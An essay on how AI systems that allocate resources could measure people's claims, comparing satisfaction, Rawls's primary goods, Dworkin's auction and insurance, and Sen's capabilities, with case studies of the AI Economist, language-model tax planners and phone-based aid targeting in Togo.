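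In 1975 Scanlon called his own reasons for using objective standards "inconclusive and possibly circular". We may be calling food urgent because people owe it to one another, and then saying they owe it because it is urgent. One way to avoid this circularity is to treat the ranking of urgency as something people construct to settle claims despite their different aims. The monument builder can accept such a ranking without agreeing that food matters more than his god, once he sees that if devotion created claims, he would have to help pay for monuments to gods he believes are false.

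In the 1996 lecture, Scanlon replied to the circularity worry more directly. He argued that a justification is circular if it presupposes the principle it is meant to support, but that it is unrealistic to demand one with no moral content. An objective measure may therefore rest on moral ideas, as long as they don't already assume the conclusion. This seems right, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped for a morally neutral measure.

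### Why Rawls compared what people hold

In his 1982 essay "Social Unity and Primary Goods", Rawls reached a similar conclusion by starting from disagreement about how to live. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Citizens of a free society hold conflicting views of what makes a life good, and will go on doing so.
2. Public institutions should compare citizens' claims by a standard that all of them can accept and can see applied.
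3. Ranking citizens by satisfaction, or by how good their lives are overall, requires a shared view of what makes a life good.
4. So no such ranking can be the public standard.
5. Whatever their aims, citizens need certain all-purpose means, which Rawls called primary goods, and others can see roughly who has how much.
6. Citizens can adjust their aims to the means they can fairly expect, so it is fair for them to bear the cost of expensive aims.
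7. So institutions should compare claims by people's shares of primary goods.

A defender of the WELLBY will probably deny step 3. People answer the survey by their own standards, so a monk and a banker can both report a 7 without agreeing about what matters in life. But treating the two answers as equal implies that the monk and the banker are equally well off, and the monk, who may think the banker's life is empty, has no reason to accept that. The defender can reply that the answers are treated as equal only for public purposes, which implies nothing about whose life is better. I think that is a good reply, but it shifts the dispute to step 6, because a public rule that raises the lowest satisfaction makes each citizen responsible for the cost of everyone else's aims.

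Step 6 is also why Ben gets nothing extra. Rawls thought that excusing people from the cost of their tastes would treat them as passive carriers of desires they can't revise. This argument applies better to Ben than to Cohen's hater of tap water, and it doesn't apply at all to Ana, who can't adjust her need for a wheelchair. Chitra's contentment doesn't reduce what she can claim, even if she seems to have adjusted her aims too well, because Rawls asked people to adapt only to a fair share and his standard ignores satisfaction.

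A standard like this deliberately leaves out a great deal. Scanlon points out that two people could score equally on Rawls's measure, or on Sen's measure of capabilities, even if one is much happier and more successful, because both measures cover only the parts of a life that basic institutions are responsible for. He also doubts that any general theory could settle how much weight to give enjoyment relative to success in one's aims. How well someone is doing depends partly on the aims she has chosen, and people who choose rules for everyone don't yet know what those aims will be. They can still argue about particular kinds of help and opportunity that everyone has reason to want. The resulting score measures what people can claim from one another, so a developer would be wrong to treat it as a complete account of how someone's life is going.

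### Objective interests as a target for AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies these arguments to AI by comparing six things a system could follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are a poor guide, partly because people adapt to deprivation, as Chitra may have done. People also have preferences about how others live, so a system that added preferences up would count a neighbour's disapproval of someone's sexuality against that person. Following informed preferences doesn't solve this, because a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or somebody else.

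Gabriel sees much merit in objective interests, which include health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. A system that served them wouldn't help people harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others. He also argues that disagreement about them is relatively narrow, since most people accept that well-being has some core elements, even if these vary somewhat between times and places.

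That is plausible as a claim about what belongs on the list, but much less plausible as a claim about priorities, which an engineer would have to express as numbers. Ana, Ben and Chitra could all agree that health and education matter and still disagree about whether to spend the 12 units on a clinic or a classroom. Gabriel's discussion of human rights contains a similar difficulty. Rights against violence and interference have wide support, but they rarely specify what a system should aim for. Rights to goods such as food and health care give designers more guidance but have much less support. He also cites a 2019 survey of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and justice, but substantive disagreement about what they meant and how to implement them.

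Gabriel calls the interest-based account incomplete for three further reasons. First, it doesn't settle trade-offs between people. Punishing an innocent scapegoat might prevent a riot and serve the collective interest, but it would still be wrong. Second, it doesn't settle whose interests count, including whether those of animals and future people do. Third, it leaves out values other than welfare, such as the value of the natural environment in itself. If the city could raise 12 units by felling a remote wood that nobody visits or benefits from, a score built only from residents' lives would favour felling it.

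Designers could meet some of these objections within a welfare metric, by adding weights and floors to deal with many trade-offs and widening the list of stakeholders to include animals. But no measure of how well people are doing gives a reason to protect the wood for its own sake, or accounts for the scapegoat's right not to be punished. A developer who cares about those things needs limits that don't come from the metric.

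### Letting a fair process choose the principles

Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people could fairly agree on despite their different values. One method he considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own social position or moral beliefs. He suggests that they would want AI to be safe, would probably value human control, and might insist that AI work to the greatest benefit of the least well off.

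Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that the right target for an AI system is whatever principles a fair process produces. They reject the familiar views that AI should follow human intentions or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither view takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, and both give too little guidance when a system affects many parties. For example, the city's system could be helpful to the official who runs it, honest with everybody and harmless, and its designers still wouldn't know which resident should get the money.

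The proposal depends on fair processes, and few exist so far. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts AI alignment with the law. Members of the public can contact legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, but few alignment techniques offer them anything comparable. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI (training a model on a written set of principles). They conclude that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of the three gives a controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy.

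Voting is an obvious way to settle disagreements about values. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025), it is appealing because a democratic decision offers a political justification in place of a theoretical one when nobody can show which moral view is correct. But Steingrüber and Baum also worry that a majority that decides how an AI system behaves may illegitimately coerce everyone else by imposing its values on them. They lean towards a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

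A cheaper option, which would also scale better than public meetings, is to have the AI system anticipate the objections of the people it affects. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that a modified version of this approach, centred on impartial deliberation, could help identify principles. However, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites evidence that language models' simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on ethically contested questions, so for now it is safer to ask the people affected.

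### A standard for each role

Tan and colleagues doubt that one set of principles should govern every AI system. They propose that each system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by stakeholders. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while an assistant should avoid harmful language and refuse to harm third parties for its user. Their reasons are largely practical. A system that maximised everyone's combined preferences would need unrealistically benevolent developers and would give enormous power to whoever built it. Negotiated standards require less benevolence, because largely self-interested parties can expect to gain from them.

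Some of these standards don't require a welfare metric. For the model that generates copyrighted stories, Tan and colleagues would consider giving copyright holders a veto. A system that respects the veto doesn't have to estimate how much readers would gain or authors would lose. Likewise, a self-driving car stops at a red light without working out whose journey matters most.

In other roles, an AI system divides something scarce among people who all have a claim to it. A housing system might have the agreed standard "house those in greatest need first", which requires a measure of need. The principle that AI should most benefit the least well off likewise requires a way to identify them. Gabriel's 2022 essay follows Rawls here and applies the principle to shares of primary goods.

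Fair procedures can need a measure too. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A weighted lottery is one way to do that. If Ana's, Ben's and Chitra's claims had strengths of 3, 1 and 2, their chances of winning the 12 units would be a half, a sixth and a third. The draw is easy to run and check, but the residents would first have to agree on these strengths. Tan and colleagues mention a rule that gives all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, and that rule also requires comparing objections between people.

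So for systems that allocate things, fair processes and role standards mostly guide the choice of a welfare metric and don't remove the need for one. Gabriel and Tan might accept this and still worry about how developers would use the metric. Both contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025), which warns against collapsing diverse human values into oversimplified metrics. One of its examples is education, where political pressure focuses debate on raising standardised test scores, and nobody articulates the goal of producing creative or well-rounded citizens. Much of the appeal of test scores is that they are easy to check. The richer models of value that Edelman and colleagues prefer might capture more of what people care about, but by their own account these models are still mostly theoretical.

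People can also use a measure to inform a public decision without letting it determine the outcome. The philosopher James Lenman thinks the findings of cost-benefit analysis can sometimes be a legitimate input to political deliberation, but not a substitute for it. The three residents could use a welfare metric in the same way. They might quickly agree that the 12 units should go to whoever is worst off, then debate at length whether the cost of Ana's wheelchair equipment counts.

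## Resources as the measure

If the city compares residents by income alone, the system gives the first 4 units to Chitra, who has the lowest income, which brings her level with Ana at 10. It then splits the other 8 evenly, and both reach 14. Chitra gets 8 units in all, Ana gets 4, and Ben, whose income is 20, gets nothing. Ben's costly tastes and Chitra's contentment no longer affect the result, but neither do Ana's equipment and transport costs, which take 6 of her 14 units and leave her 8 to live on.

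### Primary goods

Income is one item on the best-known list of resources, Rawls's primary goods. The others are rights, liberties, opportunities, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) quotes Rawls's early description of primary goods as things that "every rational man is presumed to want". Rawls later described them as what people need as free citizens. The list leaves out natural goods such as health and intelligence, which institutions can influence but can't hand out.

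An official can find out roughly how much of each good a person has without knowing how she feels or what she wants from life. The law shows whether she may vote, and tax records show what she earns. The social bases of self-respect are also matters of public fact. One of them is equal standing before the law, which someone can have while still thinking little of herself.

Comparisons become difficult when one person has more of one good and less of another, which is called the index problem. Suppose Dina may vote and speak freely but earns 10, while Emil earns 20 and may do neither. Rawls wouldn't weigh Emil's money against his missing rights, because he gives basic liberties priority and holds that no economic gain can justify taking them away. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disputed that priority, and even if it holds, it doesn't settle how to weigh the other goods. If Farah has an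 income of 14 and 4 occupations open to her, and Gita has an income of 10 and 7 occupations, then counting each occupation as 1 unit of income gives Farah 18 and Gita 17. Counting each as 2 units gives them 22 and 24, which makes Farah worse off instead of Gita.

Rawls hoped the problem of weighting different goods would be small in practice. Once everyone has the same liberties, only the remaining goods need weights, and people with few opportunities usually have low incomes too. A society that gives priority to the worst off also needs weights mainly for that group, so he suggested asking which mix of goods a typical member of the group would rationally prefer. This shortcut is sensible, but it reintroduces preferences into a measure that was meant to avoid them. Sen, who faced the same problem with his own measure, expected shared preferences to settle part of the ranking and social conventions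 to settle the rest.

Opportunities are also harder than money for an AI system to distribute. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich point out in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) that Rawls wanted equally talented and motivated children to have equal chances to develop their abilities. By the time an automated system is choosing between job applicants, it is too late to give them those chances. Computer scientists have therefore reinterpreted his principle as a rule about how to compare the applicants.

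### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin proposed letting a market set the weights. In a companion to the 1981 article about Louis and his plovers' eggs, he imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an uninhabited island where nobody has a prior claim to anything. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells as money, and an auctioneer puts every item up for sale, splitting it into smaller lots if anyone asks. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer. People can then change their bids and run the auction again until everyone is satisfied with the outcome.

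The finished division passes what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Anyone who had preferred another bundle could have bought it with their own shells.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chitra have 100 shells each, and the island has 20 bottles of claret and 50 loaves. Ben spends everything on claret, and the others each spend half on claret and half on bread. Together they spend 200 shells on claret, so a bottle costs 10 shells and Ben gets 10 bottles. Ana and Chitra get 5 bottles and 25 loaves each. Ben may still be the least satisfied, but he wouldn't trade his bundle for either of theirs. If the others had no interest in claret, his 100 shells would have bought all 20 bottles. His taste is expensive only because other people want the same thing, and the price he pays reflects what they give up.

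The auction handles costly tastes without investigating anyone's feelings or past. It also solves part of the index problem, because its prices give relative weights for goods such as claret and bread. But nobody should be able to buy more votes or a fairer trial, so the auction gives no weights for liberties.

### Insurance against disability

An equal number of shells doesn't give Ana an equal chance to live as she wants, because she has to spend some of hers on a wheelchair. Dworkin considered compensating people for disabilities before the auction but rejected the idea. No sum would fully make up for some disabilities, so compensation could use up all the resources, and it would need a standard of normal ability that he thought nobody could supply.

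Ronald Dworkin asked how much disability insurance people would have bought if they had equal wealth and knew how common each disability was, but thought themselves as likely as anyone else to have it. The government can then charge everyone the premium as a tax and pay the insured sum to people who have the disability.

Suppose the three residents pool their incomes and the city's 12 units, which gives them 16 each. One of them will need 6 units of equipment and transport. Without insurance, that person would have 10 left and the others 16. Insurance that pays 6 costs each of them 2, since one person in three will claim. With insurance, everyone has 14 to live on, whoever turns out to need the wheelchair. A cautious person would buy it, because it removes the risk without lowering what she can expect on average.

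The real city can't tax Ben, but it can pay Ana the insured 6 out of its 12 units and use the other 6 to raise the lowest remaining incomes. Ana then gets 7 in all, Chitra gets 5, and both have 11 to live on.

Ben can't claim on a policy like this just because he likes claret. Dworkin separated disabilities from tastes by asking whether the person would rather be without them. Ben is glad that he appreciates good wine, but someone with a craving he wishes he didn't have may count as disabled. So could the person in Cohen's example who finds tap water revolting. Cohen's *Equality of What?*, which shares its title with Sen's lecture, draws the distinction differently and proposes "equality of access to advantage", where advantage includes more than resources.

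Insurance works less well when a disability makes money less useful. Someone insuring against constant, untreatable pain might prefer to have her money if she stays healthy and can enjoy it. She would buy little cover, or even a policy that paid out if she stayed healthy. The economist John Roemer pressed this objection, which resembles the one Sen made to utilitarianism. The objection doesn't affect Ana much, because her disability imposes a fixed cost, and once she has paid it, money is as useful to her as to anyone.

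Dworkin extended the scheme to earning power. People would also insure against having low-paying skills, and a government could collect the premiums through an income tax. But it can observe what people earn but not what they could earn, so high tax rates may lead skilled people to work less. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and AI researchers have trained a system on it.

### Training a tax policy on equality and productivity

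Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy whose agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. A skilled builder earns up to 30 coins for a house and an unskilled one as few as 10. A separate neural network, the planner, sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each simulated year, and the agents share the revenue equally. The planner sees what the agents own but not how skilled they are. Agents and planner learn together by trial and error. The agents try to gain coins without too much labour, while the planner tries to raise a measure of social welfare, which in one version is equality times productivity:

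$$W = \left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\times\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i, \qquad G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|C_i-C_j|}{2N\sum_{i} C_i}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of coins agent $i$ has, and $G$ is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything.

The formula contains a comparison between people that is easy to miss. If we list the agents from poorest to richest, it simplifies to

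$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-i)}{N-1}\,C_{(i)}.$$

With three people, this score is twice the lowest amount plus the middle one, and the highest doesn't count. The incomes of Chitra, Ana and Ben start at 6, 10 and 20, which gives a score of 22. Raising Chitra and Ana to 14 gives 42, the best score the city can get from its 12 units. Burning some of Ben's money wouldn't lower the score as long as he stayed the richest, and anyone who adopts this objective should be prepared to defend that.

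Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's tax rates with no taxation, a version of the US federal schedule, and the Saez formula, a standard method of calculating tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. In an economy simple enough for the Saez formula to be optimal, the planner learned nearly the same rates. On equality multiplied by productivity, it scored over 12% higher than the Saez formula in the main four-agent economy and 8.6% higher with ten agents, even though high earners learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between years. An earlier paper from the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than without taxes.

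The choice of welfare measure affected which policies looked good. The Saez rates always beat the US schedule on a sum of the agents' utilities that gave more weight to poorer agents, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's own ranking also depends on the welfare measure, and that this ranking assumes people can respond only through the actions in the simulation.

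The product also leaves out effort. An agent who earns ten more coins by working twice as hard raises it as much as one who earns them easily. The weighted sum of utilities does subtract labour, and Rawls later considered adding leisure to the primary goods.

The policy was hard to justify, even though coins are easy to count. The planner set its highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just above and below. Zheng and colleagues could give no intuitive explanation of the schedules it learned. Citizens who asked why their rate was higher than a richer neighbour's could be told only that it had raised the score in a simulation. The researchers did not consider the results ready for use as real-world policy.

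### Successors with language-model agents

Later projects replaced the small neural networks with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 100 simulated workers a written persona and skills drawn from US census data, and had another language model propose tax rates. It replaced the product with a sum of utilities, each divided by the worker's income. In one version, workers also judged whether the tax system satisfied them, and lost utility if it didn't. An entrepreneur earning about $180,000, for example, was satisfied because she kept 68% of her next dollar. Including satisfaction means the score no longer measures only resources. It also brings back the problem of costly tastes, because a planner can raise the score by pleasing people who resent tax.

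In that version, the model's rates raised welfare 93% above the level under US federal rates. A Saez schedule that the researchers tuned starting from the model's solution raised it 114%. When three workers elected the planner each year, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) kept equality times productivity as the score, measuring productivity by households' average wealth. Their language-model planner had no clear advantage over the Saez and US tax schedules in the first 40 simulated months, but outscored them in the long run. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) uses a similar product, (1 − Gini index) × return on investment, to grade language models that hand out tasks.

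These simulations give conflicting results about the trade-off between equality and productivity that they are meant to balance. In the AI Economist, the untaxed economy was always the most productive, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it had low productivity and low equality. Whether redistribution lowers productivity therefore depends on how the simulated people behave, and choosing a measurable target doesn't settle that. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, reasonably treats language-model simulations as a way to generate and stress-test hypotheses alongside existing methods.

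### Finding the poorest people in Togo

The planner in the AI Economist has data on what everyone owns, but many governments don't, because most of their citizens work informally. Togo had this problem in 2020, when it wanted to extend Novissi, its emergency cash programme, to the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government and the charity GiveDirectly choose the recipients.

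They first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed thousands of phone users in those areas and trained a model to predict each person's poverty from their phone records. The model also scored the other subscribers, and the programme offered money to those ranked poorest. The programme's budget could cover 29% of the people in these areas.

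The phone model missed 53% of the people in the poorest 29%. The government's other options, such as choosing by district or occupation, would have missed between 59% and 78%. A proxy means test, which estimates what people consume from facts such as their housing and possessions, missed 37% in a simulated nationwide programme, compared with 50% for the phone model. But Togo had no up-to-date household register on which to run one.

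These error rates also depend on a proxy, because the rural survey had no data on consumption. The researchers instead identified the poorest people with a proxy means test, which captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The model was also less accurate when its data were 18 months old, and people may learn to game such scores.

Many people were left out before the algorithm could rank them. In rural areas, 33% of women and 71% of men owned a phone. Only 72% of the people who tried to register succeeded. The researchers found no systematic difference in how often the model wrongly excluded women and men. But they could check only households with matching phone records, so a woman without a phone could miss out on the money and not appear in the audit.

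The phone scores are also harder to justify publicly than direct measures of resources, because someone can check her recorded income but can't easily contest a prediction based on when and how often she makes calls. The case for using such scores in Togo was that the alternatives were worse and people needed money quickly.

A later trial, reported in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the payments helped. Of 49,083 eligible people, 27,673 were chosen at random to receive five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50 first. The others got the same total later. In a phone survey of 9,511 people before the second group was paid, those already paid had better food security (by 0.06 standard deviations), had better mental health (0.07) and rated their own economic status higher (0.04). These gains were small but statistically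 significant.

When the researchers estimated the effects from phone data instead, they got different results. Phone records predicted poverty moderately well but were much worse at predicting food security and mental health. They were therefore useful for choosing recipients but not for measuring whether the money had helped. An AI system that distributed aid and evaluated the results with the same phone scores could have concluded that the programme achieved little.

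*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared the phone method with alternatives in Bangladesh and reanalysed the data from Togo. In Bangladesh, proxy means tests were the most accurate at finding households with low consumption, followed by phone data and then meetings where neighbours ranked one another. But surveying every household is expensive, so when a programme's budget is small relative to the number of households it must screen, the cheaper phone method leaves more money for the poor and can do more good overall. The researchers estimated it would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

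The neighbours were more likely to select widows and widowers. That counts as an error if the aim is to find the people who consume least, but the neighbours may have been responding to needs that consumption doesn't measure.

### What Ana can do with 14

Sen objected in his 1979 lecture that resources matter because of what people can do with them, and people differ greatly in how much they can do with the same amount. Rawls's principle of favouring those with the smallest share of primary goods gives a disabled person neither more nor less because of the disability. Sen called this focus on goods a kind of "fetishism". He argued that the problem extends beyond a few unusual cases, since health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size change what people need.

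Ana resembles Sen's example of a disabled person with a cheerful disposition. Neither her rating of 8 nor her income of 14 shows that she has trouble getting about. This problem can't arise in the AI Economist, because its agents differ in skill but a given action requires the same labour from each of them.

Rawls first replied that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of people whose fate arouses pity. Sen answered that leaving such people out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Rawls later gave a better reply, explaining that his theory starts with citizens whose abilities fall within a normal range and leaves illness and accidents to legislators, who know how common various conditions are and what treatment costs. Citizens' primary goods then include an assured level of health care, which people draw on according to need. This health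 care could well pay for Ana's wheelchair. But to set the level of care, legislators have to consider what people can do with and without it, which is largely what Sen was asking for.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge defended resources more firmly in a 2002 article. He accepted that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, but denied that justice requires institutions to compensate for every such difference. Institutions owe each citizen a fair share of resources, defined with ordinary human needs in mind, and they must not design public services around only some people's bodies. Suppose 4 of Ana's 6 units go to taxis because the city's buses have no ramps. Pogge can say that she gets less than her share of a public resource, and that the city should fix the buses. The other 2 units pay for the wheelchair itself. The city didn't cause her need for one, so although she may have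 a claim to help with that cost, on his view it isn't clearly a claim of justice.

Pogge also argued that compensating people for differences in natural ability requires the state to rank some citizens as inferior to others, which is insulting. This is a serious objection to a system that publishes a score for each person's body. It is less persuasive against paying Ana's bills, because the city can reimburse a wheelchair without declaring her life worse than anyone else's.

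If the city acted on all these replies, Ana could get most of what she needs. It could provide the wheelchair as health care, put ramps on the buses, and subtract any remaining costs from her income before comparing it with Chitra's. Outsiders could check all of this from receipts, and Dworkin's insurance test would explain why Ben can't claim the cost of his claret.

But receipts record only what people manage to buy. If the city had no ramps and no taxis that could take a wheelchair, Ana would spend 2 units on her equipment and nothing on transport. Her income after costs would rise from 8 to 12, even though she would be unable to leave her street.

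## Capabilities as the measure

Sen proposed comparing people by what they can do and be. His measure would count it as a loss if someone could no longer leave their street. A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or getting about. A person's capability is the set of functionings they could really achieve and can choose from. Writers also use "capabilities" to mean real opportunities in particular areas of life, such as health or friendship.

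### Fasting and starving

Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning as far as food goes, but only the person who is fasting could eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* concludes that we have to look at people's freedom as well as what they achieve. If a city sent food to everyone who had eaten nothing all day, some of it would go to people fasting for Ramadan.

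People often have good reasons to turn down a functioning. Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, cites Nussbaum's examples of people who choose celibacy or give up leisure for their work. Governments also can't make anyone play or fall in love, but can only create the opportunity.

How much a person can do with a resource depends on conversion factors, which *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) divides into personal, social and environmental factors. A bicycle greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does little for someone in a desert. Social norms can matter as much as physical surroundings. A law that keeps children in school until they are 18 may do less for girls in neighbourhoods that disapprove of girls staying that long.

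The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes the approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being, so anyone who wants to judge an AI system by it has to make it more precise.

### A model of what a person can reach

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build a formal model on Sen's notation. It describes a person's situation with four ingredients:

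- $x$, her resources, which she picks from the set $X$ of everything practically accessible to her
- $c$, her characteristics, such as eyesight or knowing how to read
- $s$, the conditions of her society, including its infrastructure and norms
- $f$, a pattern of use, which she picks from the set $F$ of those open to her

Together they produce a list of functionings, $b = f(x; s, c)$. For an older woman to read the books she likes, there has to be a library within her means ($x$), she has to see and know the language ($c$), the roads and local norms have to let her travel there ($s$), and she has to go and borrow the books ($f$). Her freedom is the set of all the lists she could reach:

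$$Q = \{\, b : b = f(x; s, c) \text{ for some } f \in F \text{ and } x \in X \,\}.$$

When a person chooses, she controls $x$ and $f$ but not $c$ or $s$. An AI system can change her resources, her characteristics or her society, even if she never uses it. London and Heidari mention a job applicant who doesn't know that software has filtered out her application.

A simple version compares the three residents on two functionings: whether someone gets about, and how much money she has left for everything else. Ana, with an income of 10, can pay 6 for equipment and transport and get about with 4 left, or pay 2 for the wheelchair alone and stay on her street with 8 left. Chitra can get about with 6 left, and Ben can do so with 20. Ben can reach everything the others can and more, so we can rank him best off without weighing one functioning against the other. Ana and Chitra are harder to rank,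 because Chitra can't have 8 left even if she stays on her street, and Ana can't get about with 6 left.

London and Heidari add a set of minimums, $\theta$, for the basic capabilities that everyone needs in order to form and pursue a plan of life. They suggest Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health and affiliation. A function $r$ converts functionings into levels of these capabilities, and a person's real freedom is the part of $Q$ that meets every minimum:

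$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \geq \theta \,\}.$$

If getting about is one of the minimums, staying in no longer counts as acceptable for Ana. She then has 4 to live on and Chitra has 6, so Ana is worst off. The city's system gives her the first 2 units, which brings her level with Chitra, and splits the other 10 equally between the two. Ana receives 7, Chitra receives 5 and both end up with 11, as under Dworkin's insurance scheme.

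But insurance could only pay Ana money. In a city with no ramps or accessible taxis, Ana's $Q^*$ is empty no matter how much the system pays her. The city would have to change $s$ by buying different buses.

Ben is worst off by satisfaction, Chitra by income and Ana by capability, even though the facts and the rule of helping the worst off were the same each time. That rule also comes from outside the model, since London and Heidari don't try to settle whose interests should come first.

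The minimums may vary with $c$, because no help could bring some people with profound disabilities up to the usual level. A designer should use this allowance sparingly. If the city lowered Ana's minimum for getting about because she can't walk, the score would no longer show that she lacked anything.

### What a system may do to someone's options

London and Heidari set two conditions for an interaction to be morally permissible. The first is that it must not empty a person's $Q^*$. Suppose an AI system that dispatches taxis withdraws the accessible ones from Ana's district to shorten average waiting times. Ana's income after costs rises from 4 to 8, but she can no longer meet the minimum for getting about, so the system has violated the condition.

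The second condition protects people's own plans. Let $v(b)$ record how well a list of functionings serves each of someone's considered goals, with a separate entry for each goal, such as career and family. One life is better than another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on one. Let $M$ be the set of lives within her reach that no other reachable life beats. If $Q'$ is her freedom after the interaction, the condition is that

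$$\text{for every } b \in M \text{ there is some } b' \in Q' \text{ with } v(b') \geq v(b).$$

In other words, for each of the best lives she could have led before, she can still lead one that is at least as good for each of her goals. A system may remove options she has no use for, but not options her plans depend on.

The first condition is weak, as London and Heidari acknowledge. A system could take away most of what a person can do and still satisfy it, as long as one acceptable way of living remained. The second is very demanding. If Ben's best life uses his whole income, a tax of 1 unit violates the condition, and a planner like the one in the AI Economist would violate it constantly. London and Heidari say that people are free to pursue only plans that respect everyone else's basic entitlements, but the formula covers one person at a time and has no term for those entitlements. The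 city's system avoids the problem because it only hands money out.

An interaction can be permissible without doing anyone much good. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only adds options that someone might want. For many users, being able to play music on a smart speaker without picking up a phone is a weak benefit. A benefit is meaningful if it improves $Q^*$, above all by lifting someone over a minimum, or improves the best lives in $M$. An app could therefore add thousands of options to a person's life without giving her a meaningful benefit. A system that plans meals and shopping for someone in early cognitive decline could improve both $Q^*$ and the best lives in $M$, by protecting her health and letting her go on cooking for friends.

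### Assistance, paternalism, coercion and domination

The model can also distinguish help from several things that resemble it. In one of London and Heidari's cases, an older woman's child installs a monitoring system in her home. If she wants to keep living alone and the monitor makes that possible, it assists her by widening her choice among lives she values. It also makes her dependent on it, so a fault in the device could leave her unable to live the way she wanted.

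If her son installs it because he values her safety, though she cares more about her privacy, he is acting paternalistically. London and Heidari allow this only when he knows what she would choose if she were well informed, she is unaware of some fact that would change her choice, he can't tell her in time, and the burden on her is proportionate. In their example, a man is so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and his friend drags him off. An AI system might meet the same standard if a drinker installed it while sober to block messages he would send when drunk. London and Heidari expect such cases to be rare and don't recommend designing systems to be paternalistic, because a system's estimate of what someone values will often be wrong.

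The son coerces his mother if he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts the monitor, because the threat makes refusing worse for her than it was and he has no right to do that. He deceives her if he hides how much the monitor records. He dominates her if he has so much power over her information or circumstances that she does what he wants regardless of her own goals. London and Heidari count unjustified paternalism and exploitation, in which someone uses her for material gain, as kinds of domination.

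In all of these cases, the same device could be on the wall and leave her with the same options. The cases differ in why her son installed it, what he knows about her and whether he threatened her. Nobody can infer those facts from $Q$ and $Q'$ alone.

That is one reason to doubt that software could apply the model by itself, and London and Heidari don't intend it to. They acknowledge the temptation to automate compliance with their criteria, but expect serious ethical and technical difficulties. They want to give people who build AI and people who study its ethics a shared vocabulary. The model also has no single quantity for an optimiser to maximise, because $v$ keeps a person's goals separate and so often can't rank two lives. It treats $v$ as fixed, so it can't yet be used to assess a chatbot that changes what its users want. The two conditions work better as limits on a system than as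 its objective, and the definitions of benefit work better as tests of it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that uses a measure of human power inspired by the capability approach.

### Treating what people do as what they can do

Even if the model is used only as a test, someone has to find out what people could do, including the things they never do. For example, an official can see that a man isn't eating, but can't see whether he could have eaten.

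The usual workaround is to record functionings and treat them as evidence of capability. Researchers have used records of whether someone has been assaulted to judge whether she can keep herself safe, and the Multidimensional Poverty Index uses facts such as whether children attend school. This is reasonable for things that almost everyone wants. For example, if a third of a district is undernourished, very few of those people are likely to have chosen to fast.

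Al-Janabi asked 943 people in the UK what they were able to do (their capabilities) and what they actually did (their functionings) in five areas of life. The answers matched 86% of the time. Capability was higher in 12% of cases, and in the other 2% people reported doing more than they were able to do, which is impossible. So functionings look like a good proxy for capabilities on any single answer. But about a third of the people reported higher capability than functioning in at least one area, most often in achieving and progressing in life.

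The size of the gaps also varied by group. People with degrees reported much the same functionings as people without them, but higher capabilities. A system that recorded only functionings would have missed that difference. Al-Janabi suggests that spending on health care may look more attractive if the aim is to raise functionings, and spending on education if the aim is to raise capabilities.

All the respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis, so the percentages may not hold for the whole population. More importantly, the survey didn't ask why people did less than they could. Some may have chosen to, while others may have felt held back by their circumstances and so had less of a real choice.

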